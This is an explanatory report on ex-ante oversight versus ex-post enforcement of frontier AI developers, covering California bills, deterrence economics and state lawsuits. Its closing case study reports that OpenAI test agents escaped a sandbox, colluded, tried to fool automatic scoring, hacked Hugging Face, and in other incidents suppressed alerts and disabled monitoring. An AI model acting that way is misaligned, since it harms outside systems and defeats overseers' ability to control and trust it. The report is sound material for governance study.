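# Independent access before release or prosecution after harm: two models of AI oversight

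## What are the two models, and when does each act?

Governments can oversee the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence in two broad ways. They can arrange for outsiders to examine a model before its release, or they can investigate and sue the company after something goes wrong. Lawyers use the term ex-ante oversight for checks, duties or permissions that apply before harm occurs, and ex-post enforcement for investigations, lawsuits and penalties that follow harm or a breach of law.

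The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Each statute defines them differently. California's main law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Congress has passed no equivalent, so much of the American oversight happens in the states. The central figure there is often the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, who can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf.

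### One model through five stages

Suppose a large Californian developer is training a new model. Training can take months, and the model develops abilities that the developer may not expect or notice. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one of its main reasons for regulating such models. People outside the company know very little at this stage. They can read the general safety plan that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and an employee who sees something alarming can go to the authorities under the law's whistleblower protections. An official who received the tip could investigate whether the company had broken the law, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to halt a training run.

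California came close to a stronger rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol before training began and a means of shutting the model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A CSIS analysis that runs to June 2026 concluded that shutdown powers had lost support, and found none in the newer state bills. But in November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

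Once the model works, staff test it, for instance by setting it hacking tasks inside a sealed-off computer environment. Some outsiders may also get access at this stage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, has agreements to evaluate models before release with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Other outsiders find out about a test because it affects them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Alabama's attorney general then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for evidence (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*).

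SB 53 does require developers to report "critical safety incidents", as defined in the statute, to the state. But it is unclear whether that attack, or any other incident of the past year, met the definition, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of her bill AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. Much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents therefore comes from companies that chose to report them. In these incidents, a system acts outside its developer's limits and the developer fails to stop it in time.

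Internal use is the stage most easily overlooked. The developer uses the unreleased model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, and gives it access to real systems. The California Legislature's digest of SB 53 mentions reports to the state on catastrophic risk from internal use, which the bill exempts from the public records law. So the state's Office of Emergency Services may learn of a danger from reports that journalists and researchers cannot obtain under that law. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty if the company fails to comply with SB 53. AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would go further and require a risk assessment before internal use starts.

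All of this assumes that the company has noticed the problem, and a reporting duty doesn't help until it has. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

At release, the company makes the model available to customers or the public and publishes more information about it. Any outside evaluators may have finished their work by then. CSIS found that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only require a developer to disclose whether it used a third-party evaluator, whereas Illinois made third-party evaluation compulsory. Under SB 53, the company decides whether to release the model. In June 2026, the federal government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but this restricted who could use those models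 and did not create a general system for approving models.

Once a model is in public use, many more people can see what it does, including users, victims, reporters, academics and rival companies. They see some things that nobody could have tested for. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that a system's performance may change when someone connects it to a web browser or another tool, and that nobody can anticipate every interaction between two AI systems. It therefore wants monitoring to continue after release. Officials and courts also have the most to act on at this stage, because there are injured people, public statements to compare with events, and a product on sale that consumer law can apply to.

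### Forms of ex-ante oversight

Arrangements called "independent access" differ mostly in what the outsider examines and what happens if they find a problem.

An evaluation tests what a particular AI model can do or tends to do. An independent evaluator, a person or body outside the developer, might check whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, or whether its safeguards hold when someone asks for help with a weapon. The result applies to the version tested, under the conditions of the test. If the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, it may need another test.

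An audit is wider because it compares a developer's conduct or claims with a stated standard, checking, for example, whether the company followed its own safety plan or whether its risk reports are accurate. Much of that work involves records and interviews, and an auditor could do some of it without running the model. California has started to regulate people in both jobs. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems for risk, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The executive order of the same month requires officials to post the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to study whether frontier companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments should need independent verification.

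A company that needs a licence must wait for an official's approval before releasing its model, whereas without that requirement it may release the model unless somebody stops it. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, and Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for deployment and potentially for development. SB 1047 would instead have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Under such a ban, the developer first judges its own model, and the state can contest that judgement later.

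The fourth form is a continuous presence. AB 1 would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large developers, defined as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The September order had raised a milder version, in which verification organisations would be based on site but carry out periodic audits and evaluations. An evaluator who is there every day could, in principle, notice problems during training, long before there is a finished model to test. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the European think tank CFG, argues more generally for early oversight, because tests shortly before deployment are useful but do not cover the important risks that come from development itself.

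Access alone gives an outsider no power to stop a release. An evaluator who finds something dangerous can tell the company and, if the terms of access allow, the government or the public, but the company decides what to do next. In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett described a possible process in which companies would release such models only after proving them safe. CSIS reports that the executive order that followed in June instead set up a voluntary framework, under which participating companies may give the government access before release. AB 1 would add a power to act, but would give it to the Office of Emergency Services rather than to the embedded evaluators. Using information from the evaluators, the office could issue emergency orders to contain a critical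 safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

### Forms of ex-post enforcement

"Prosecution" is slightly misleading in this debate, because most of the cases are civil. In a criminal prosecution, the state charges a company or person with a crime and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can bring a fine or, for a person, prison.

Civil enforcement by an attorney general carries no prison sentence and usually requires a lower standard of proof than criminal prosecution. It tends to begin with an investigation, in which the office can use subpoenas, and may end in a settlement or a lawsuit seeking penalties and a change of conduct. The attorney general does not always need a law written for AI. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate, coordinated civil suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. Zweifel-Keegan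 explains in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the suits relied on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, and alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while accelerating its safety testing.

Federal agencies have separate powers and may pursue the same company at the same time. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a civil investigative subpoena on OpenAI one day after news that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was likely to escalate its own civil probe of OpenAI and other developers.

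Private lawsuits don't require a prosecutor or other official to agree that the case is worth bringing. A person or company that has suffered harm can sue for damages, and advocacy groups sometimes sue to change what a company does. But private plaintiffs usually have no investigative powers until the case is under way, so they start with whatever is already public.

### Cases in between

Several of the most important tools do not fit neatly into either model, because a rule can bind a company on one date and the company's compliance can be examined on another.

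The duty to publish a safety plan is the clearest example. It applies before any harm, so it is ex-ante oversight. But under SB 53 nobody approves the plan in advance, and the penalty for not complying comes later, through a civil action by the attorney general. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. AEI, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, endorses mandatory transparency as a starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On that view, the law should hold developers to their safety commitments, which means that a vague plan gives an attorney general little to enforce.

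Incident reporting also falls between the two models, because the duty arises after an event but a prompt report may let officials act before a worse one. SB 53 typically allows 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. AB 1 would shorten those periods to 24 hours and one hour, respectively.

A court can issue an injunction, an order that forbids or requires some conduct, before the harm that the plaintiffs fear occurs. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that their civil complaint cites past cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. The order would be preventive and would apply even to training, but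 the complaint still relies on evidence that became available after harm or that the companies volunteered.

Some officials support both oversight before release and enforcement after harm. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to require safety and transparency by design in AI development. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) adds that Congress should let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. Bonta is investigating OpenAI and, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), is also a formal co-sponsor of AB 1.

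### The two models compared

The two models of oversight also tend to fail differently. A check before release may pass a dangerous AI system, because good behaviour under examination does not reliably predict good behaviour in use. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* rests partly on the possibility that a system will learn an approach that works in training but fails once people rely on it. The check may also hold back a system that would have done no harm. Enforcement has the advantage of judging something that has happened, but it may come too late, or never if nobody outside finds out.

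| | Ex-ante oversight | Ex-post enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned step, such as internal use or release; none where evaluators are always present | Harm, or a suspected breach of law |
| Source of information | The model, and sometimes company records and staff | Victims, whistleblowers, incident reports and the press, then subpoenas |
| Decision-maker | The company, unless a regulator can refuse a licence or issue an order | A prosecutor, agency or private plaintiff brings the case; a court rules or the parties settle |
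| Remedy | More safeguards, delay or refusal | Civil penalties, damages or an injunction; criminal punishment in a criminal case |
| Typical error | Passing a dangerous model, or delaying a safe one | Acting too late, or missing the harm altogether |

Supporters of early access argue that civil or criminal prosecution cannot catch risks that arise while a developer is still training and testing a model, because prosecutors act only after harm or a breach has come to light. They argue that independent evaluators who can examine the model before release would find those risks in time to prevent harm.

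## When do penalties after harm suffice?

The threat of a court penalty after harm can prevent the harm, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to avoid causing it. That reason applies as much while the company is training a model as when it is selling one. But the penalty must be large enough, and likely enough, to change what the company does beforehand.

Economists have studied this question mostly through tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone injures them. The same reasoning applies to the civil penalties that an attorney general can seek, as long as the penalty grows with the harm. If a statute caps the penalty at a fixed sum, the most a company can owe under that statute is the same for a disaster as for a minor accident.

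### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, proposed four tests for choosing between liability and regulation. Later writers on the subject still start from this article.

One test of whether penalties suffice is whether a company understands its own risks better than officials do. If it does, it makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and then charge it for any harm that results. Shavell (2005), in the survey *Liability for Accidents*, showed that this reasoning applies mainly to strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The court then only has to measure the harm. Under the more common negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took too little care, so the court, much like a regulator, must also work out how much care was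 worth taking.

Another test is whether the company could pay for the full harm it might cause. If it could not, it is "judgment-proof", and the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. Deterrence also weakens if the company might not be sued, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm to it or because each victim loses too little to bother.

The remaining test is what each system costs to run. Courts and lawyers cost money only when someone has suffered harm, whereas a regulator has to check companies that would never have hurt anybody. Relying on penalties after harm therefore saves the most money where accidents are rare.

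Shavell concluded that societies already divide cases roughly this way, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose only a fraction *p* of the harms a company causes leads to payment. If each harm is worth *H* and the court charges *H*, the company expects to pay only *p* × *H* per harm. To deter it fully, the court must charge *H* / *p* each time it makes the company pay. If one harm in four leads to payment, the right penalty is four times the harm.

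This is the main economic justification for punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Shavell would impose them on a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not on one that causes harm in plain view.

Penalties work well for harms of moderate size. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 20% to 5%, preventing $150 million of expected harm each year. A company that has $1 billion and can't avoid paying damages would save the same amount in expected damages, so it would take the precaution without an inspector. If victims could trace the harm only one time in four, the expected saving would fall to $37.5 million and the company would skip the precaution. Raising damages to $4 billion would restore the incentive, but only if the company could pay that much.

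The result is different for a catastrophe. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion harm from 1% to 0.2%. That reduction of 0.8 percentage points is worth $4 billion a year to society, twice its cost. But it is worth only $400 million a year to a company that can lose at most $50 billion, so the company would not take the precaution. It would do so only if it could lose more than $250 billion, because 0.8% of $250 billion is $2 billion.

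Larger damages would not help, because a company with $50 billion loses $50 billion whether the court orders it to pay $500 billion or $2 trillion. So dividing the harm by *p*, which corrects for companies sometimes escaping liability, stops working for the largest harms.

A negligence rule does slightly better here, because a company that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. The company compares the $2 billion cost with a 1% chance of losing everything it has, and takes the precaution if it has more than $200 billion, so a company with $50 billion still declines.

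Shavell's survey covers several remedies for the judgment-proof problem, including a tax equal to the expected harm. In the example, the company would pay $5 billion a year without the precaution and $1 billion with it. It could afford either, and would take the precaution to save $4 billion. But setting the tax would require somebody to estimate the chance of catastrophe in advance, and liability was attractive because it avoided the need for that estimate.

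Compulsory insurance has a similar weakness. It improves safety if insurers can see what precautions a company takes and set their prices accordingly, but otherwise it makes the company less careful. The law can also hold a richer party, such as a parent company or a lender, responsible if that party has some control over the risk. Criminal prosecution may deter managers who would gamble with the company's assets but wouldn't risk prison.

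### Using liability and regulation together

In a mathematical companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell also worked out when each approach is best. In this model, liability alone suffices only if injurers are certain to be sued and can pay for the worst harm they might cause.

If either condition fails, but not too badly, the best policy combines liability with a minimum safety standard. The regulator in the model cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed the standard, so the regulator can set it lower. If companies have very little to lose or will almost never be sued, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the regulator.

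Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also found a case for combining liability with regulation, but for a different reason. In their model, companies can pay damages and victims do sue, but a company has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care a court will demand.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's 1987 working paper explains the effect. If the company is only slightly unsure, it takes too much care, because a little extra greatly reduces its chance of falling short. If it is very unsure, it takes too little, because extra care barely changes that chance. A minimum standard helps when the company is very unsure but makes things worse when it is only slightly unsure. Where a standard helps, officials should set it below the ideal level of care, because the threat of liability leads companies to make up the difference. Ewerhart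 and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, showed that the argument needs one further, mild assumption.

The working paper's example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology. Frontier AI is in a similar position today because courts have decided too few cases to establish what counts as reasonable care in training a model. Kolstad and colleagues also thought regulation alone might be needed where a lawsuit could not succeed, for instance when a harm is so new that its consequences are unclear but "suspected of being catastrophic".

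### The case for relying on penalties

For many AI harms, penalties have advantages over checks. The greatest is that a court can respond to whatever harm occurred, even if nobody predicted it, while an evaluator has to choose which dangers to test for and may miss the one that matters. This gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. Under strict liability, they also cannot defend themselves by pointing out that their model passed a test.

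Penalties also don't delay harmless products. If every model has to wait a month for review, users of the safe ones lose a month of benefits. Anderljung and colleagues favour regulating frontier models, but they warn that regulation could stifle innovation.

Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes, which safety rules usually don't limit. As Shavell points out, a rule may require a factory to install smoke scrubbers but will rarely require it to produce less. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has to consider that harm when deciding how much to produce. For an AI developer, the decision might include whether to train a more powerful model.

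Lawsuits also give companies fewer opportunities for regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. An agency that examines the same few developers every year will depend on them for technical help and may recruit from them. But the judge and jury change from one lawsuit to the next, and private plaintiffs can sue even if officials don't want to.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the strongest claim for liability in AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argued that liability directly addresses the central policy problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived.

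But lawsuits can also hold back useful products. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that because courts make mistakes, even a careful company may lose in court, so some companies will stay out of the market or innovate less. They argue that safety standards set in advance can encourage activity, provided that companies that meet them face lower penalties or none, which is known as a safe harbour.

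### Applying the tests to frontier developers

The knowledge test favours liability, but less clearly than it first appears. A developer knows its training methods, test results and how its staff use the model, and officials mostly learn these things from the developer. But the developer may fail to notice a dangerous capability, and officials may know things that companies don't, such as what hostile governments are trying to do with stolen models. Shavell accepts in the companion paper that if companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands, a standard can correct the mistake, whereas liability alone leaves them taking too little care.

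The largest developers are better able to pay than the $50 billion company in the example. OpenAI was already valued at $500 billion in October 2025, when employees sold some of their shares. Victims could never collect that much, because a valuation mostly reflects expected future profits, which would vanish if the company caused a disaster. But the owners would still lose the value of their shares, and deterrence depends on the owners' loss. With $500 billion at stake, the company would take the $2 billion precaution as long as it had a better than even chance of being the one blamed.

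Some harms far exceed even that. If each life is worth $10 million, an epidemic that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion of harm, 20 times OpenAI's valuation at the time. A smaller developer with a comparably dangerous model would have even less reason to be careful.

Tracing the cause may be just as difficult, since hacking by AI agents has already gone undetected for months. If a criminal gang used a model to plan an attack, investigators would have to identify the model, and a court might have to decide whether the gang could have managed without it.

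Courts have traditionally required a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Dewees (1992), in *The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation*, gives the example of pollution that raises a population's lung cancer rate by a third. No patient could win, because the chance that the pollution caused any particular case is only one in four. The developer of a model that raised the number of successful cyberattacks by a third could escape liability in the same way, unless its records linked the model to particular attacks. Courts could instead make the developer pay a quarter of the damage in every case, but they would need to know the right fraction.

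Running costs don't clearly favor either model. Lawsuits cost nothing in years when nothing goes wrong, but litigation on behalf of millions of victims would be very expensive. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so checking them all would be cheaper than inspecting an industry with thousands of firms.

Together, the tests suggest that penalties can suffice for harms that are limited in size and easy to trace, such as a data breach that costs a large developer's customers a few hundred million dollars. Penalties do not suffice for catastrophes, which is a reason to look for something better, but a check before release might not work either, because the evaluator could miss the danger.

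### Penalties for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that no company could pay for, and argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. He proposes making companies pay earlier, through punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay for the larger risk it took.

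In the earlier example, suppose near misses are ten times as likely as the $500 billion catastrophe, and the $2 billion precaution reduces both in the same proportion. The precaution then cuts the yearly chance of a near miss from 10% to 2%. Without it, the expected catastrophic harm is $5 billion a year, so a court could recover all of that on average by charging $50 billion for each near miss, which the $50 billion company can just about pay. The precaution now lowers the company's expected penalties by 8% of $50 billion, or $4 billion a year. That is more than the precaution costs, so the company takes it.

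The scheme depends on near misses being more common than catastrophes. If they were equally rare, the court would again have to charge $500 billion, which the company could not pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests that an AI system that understood its situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control, so the first visible failure could be the catastrophe itself. Weil acknowledges this limitation in an article for the Institute for Law & AI. He adds that a developer that nearly catches up with the leaders may push them to move faster and take less care, but that making it pay for the harm they go on to cause would be neither fair nor practical.

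Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by suppressing small, embarrassing failures without fixing their cause. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes to address this by basing punitive damages largely on how closely the risk of the accident is correlated with the risk of a catastrophe. A company would pay the most for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also do the most to prevent a catastrophe.

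Under Weil's proposal, courts would have to make difficult estimates of the probability and size of a disaster that did not happen, and of how much a precaution would have reduced that risk. Ordinary strict liability lets a court wait and measure the actual harm, and Weil's proposal gives up much of that advantage. American law would also have to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and punishing a near miss might require a far higher ratio.

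Weil has since put more weight on insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would combine strict liability and punitive damages with a duty to carry more insurance as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities increase. Someone would have to measure those capabilities before any harm occurred, so even a system built around liability would need some oversight in advance.

### The dispute over SB 1047

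California's legislators faced the same choice in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue guidance to developers, and allowed the state to act against inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. In July, Anthropic made its support conditional on major changes. It wanted the bill to move from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" to deterrence, so that developers would choose their own precautions and be held responsible for catastrophes they caused.

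Anthropic thought detailed official guidance was too inflexible for a technology at such an early stage. This concern, which goes back to the knowledge test, was reasonable in 2024, when experts disagreed about which precautions worked. But under Anthropic's alternative, as the arithmetic shows, a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe would have too little to fear from causing one.

In August 2024, legislators made some of the changes Anthropic wanted. They removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed enforcement before harm, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), but gave some powers to the state's Government Operations Agency, which could set binding requirements for private auditors. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm had occurred. In its letter that month,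 Anthropic described this power as much narrower than the earlier ones but "still a vector for overreach".

The company nevertheless gave the amended bill cautious support. It liked that developers would have to write safety protocols and that their liability would depend partly on those protocols. The amended bill resembled the combination Shavell's model recommends, with some duties before harm and liability afterwards. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the speaker of the California Assembly that the amendments had improved the bill but that its basic design still had substantial problems.

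Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he was not endorsing reliance on penalties alone. The following year, Wiener wrote SB 53, a lighter bill based on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

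By late 2026 Newsom had moved much closer to SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. His administration's November report included a shutdown power and baseline safety standards, both of which had been in the bill, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Newsom maintains that the veto was "the right decision at the time". Wiener thinks the risks have become much more tangible since 2024.

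Newsom's two positions are compatible if the state has learned enough in the meantime to know which precautions to require. Companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in the months before the report. These incidents are good evidence that the danger is real, but weaker evidence about which precautions would have prevented them.

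## How did prosecutors respond when OpenAI's test models hacked another company?

One of those incidents has already led to a state lawsuit. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed-off computer environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the hacking and did not plan to, so the case shows how far enforcement after harm can reach into a developer's private testing. The attorneys general who responded all used civil powers.

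### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. To see their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributed most of the attack to an internal research model trained to be persistent and used by only a few of its staff. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, also took part, with fewer safeguards than the version customers get.

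Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the systems that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level control of parts of its infrastructure, took login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a private file from a user's account. One agent changed some of Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached the live service. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

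The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's trials, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour during training, when agents sometimes earned credit after tampering with systems outside their task.

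Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a separate episode in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff who followed up found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and on 20 July they connected the two cases and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

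### The two technical reports

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and an independent report came out the same day.

According to OpenAI, the warnings began around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent reach the internet, which it should not have done. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were misusing an internal software service, but the responders on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July. Staff then discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, so they shut it down, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner.

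METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, produced the independent report with a researcher from Redwood Research. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did. They found that roughly 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some joined even after writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas earlier accounts said they were stealing an answer key.

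METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR said it knew of no important removals beyond those it had flagged. The researchers admitted they had worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this worry affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

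The report's scope is a bigger limitation for a prosecutor, because it did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. A case against the company would depend mainly on whether it ignored warnings and whether its safeguards were good enough, and most of the public evidence on both comes from OpenAI.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

The states first acted on 3 August, when 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of records and warned that a court could punish it for losing evidence. They also demanded that it not retaliate against whistleblowers, and asked it to stop hacking tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

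The letter could not force OpenAI to stop anything, and OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July. The attorneys general relied on public information, including news reports, OpenAI's blog and a technical timeline by Hugging Face. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird complained in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had been vague and had played down the breach.

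Alabama, one of the 15 states, then issued a subpoena on 20 August, which its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced four days later. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), he said he wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken state consumer protection law, in particular the Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. Several concern the test and its safety measures, and others cover records of any similar incident. One is for documents showing all losses anyone suffered from the attack, so a month after OpenAI's disclosure, Alabama still needed the company to tell it how much harm there had been.

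Marshall also wanted the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of any model test, with no date limit, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* pointed out. The list would help investigators find useful witnesses. But OpenAI would have to compile it, so its managers would learn who had complained, which is hard to reconcile with the states' earlier demand that the company protect whistleblowers. OpenAI had until 14 September to answer.

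California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation in early September. He already had some leverage over the company because he had cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement. The agreement included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. His office served a subpoena around 1 October and filed a civil suit on 16 November.

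### California's claims

California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Both are much broader than SB 53, which may not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

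The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured its customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it knew that the models were dangerous and had evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. The deception claim can apply consumer law to private testing because OpenAI made public promises about how it tested, so a company that had promised less would be harder to sue in this way.

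A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers the general public, such as a polluted river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing qualifies because it threatens any computer connected to the internet. This claim fits conduct before release better because it doesn't require the company to have promised or sold anything. But Bonta wants the court to end a danger, so he will probably have to show that the danger remains even though OpenAI has shut down the model behind most of the attack.

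That may be why the complaint covers much more than the Hugging Face hack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that agents have hacked or gained unauthorised access to public information websites and to foreign government databases containing health information. He cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

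The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because an agent that briefly opened a forbidden website and one that broke into a government database might each count as a loss of control. Bonta blames OpenAI for this uncertainty. He alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

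He has yet to prove any of this in court, and OpenAI rejects his portrayal of it as secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort since the attack to understand and address "misaligned" activity, meaning cases where agents act against its instructions or goals. In the fuller statement that Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reproduced, OpenAI listed what it had done:

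- published a detailed technical report
- commissioned and published a separate independent report
- notified the organisations affected
- strengthened safeguards across its research systems
- created a framework for identifying and disclosing further misalignment

OpenAI added that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it took misalignment seriously and would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office to share information and promote strong, practical safety standards across the industry.

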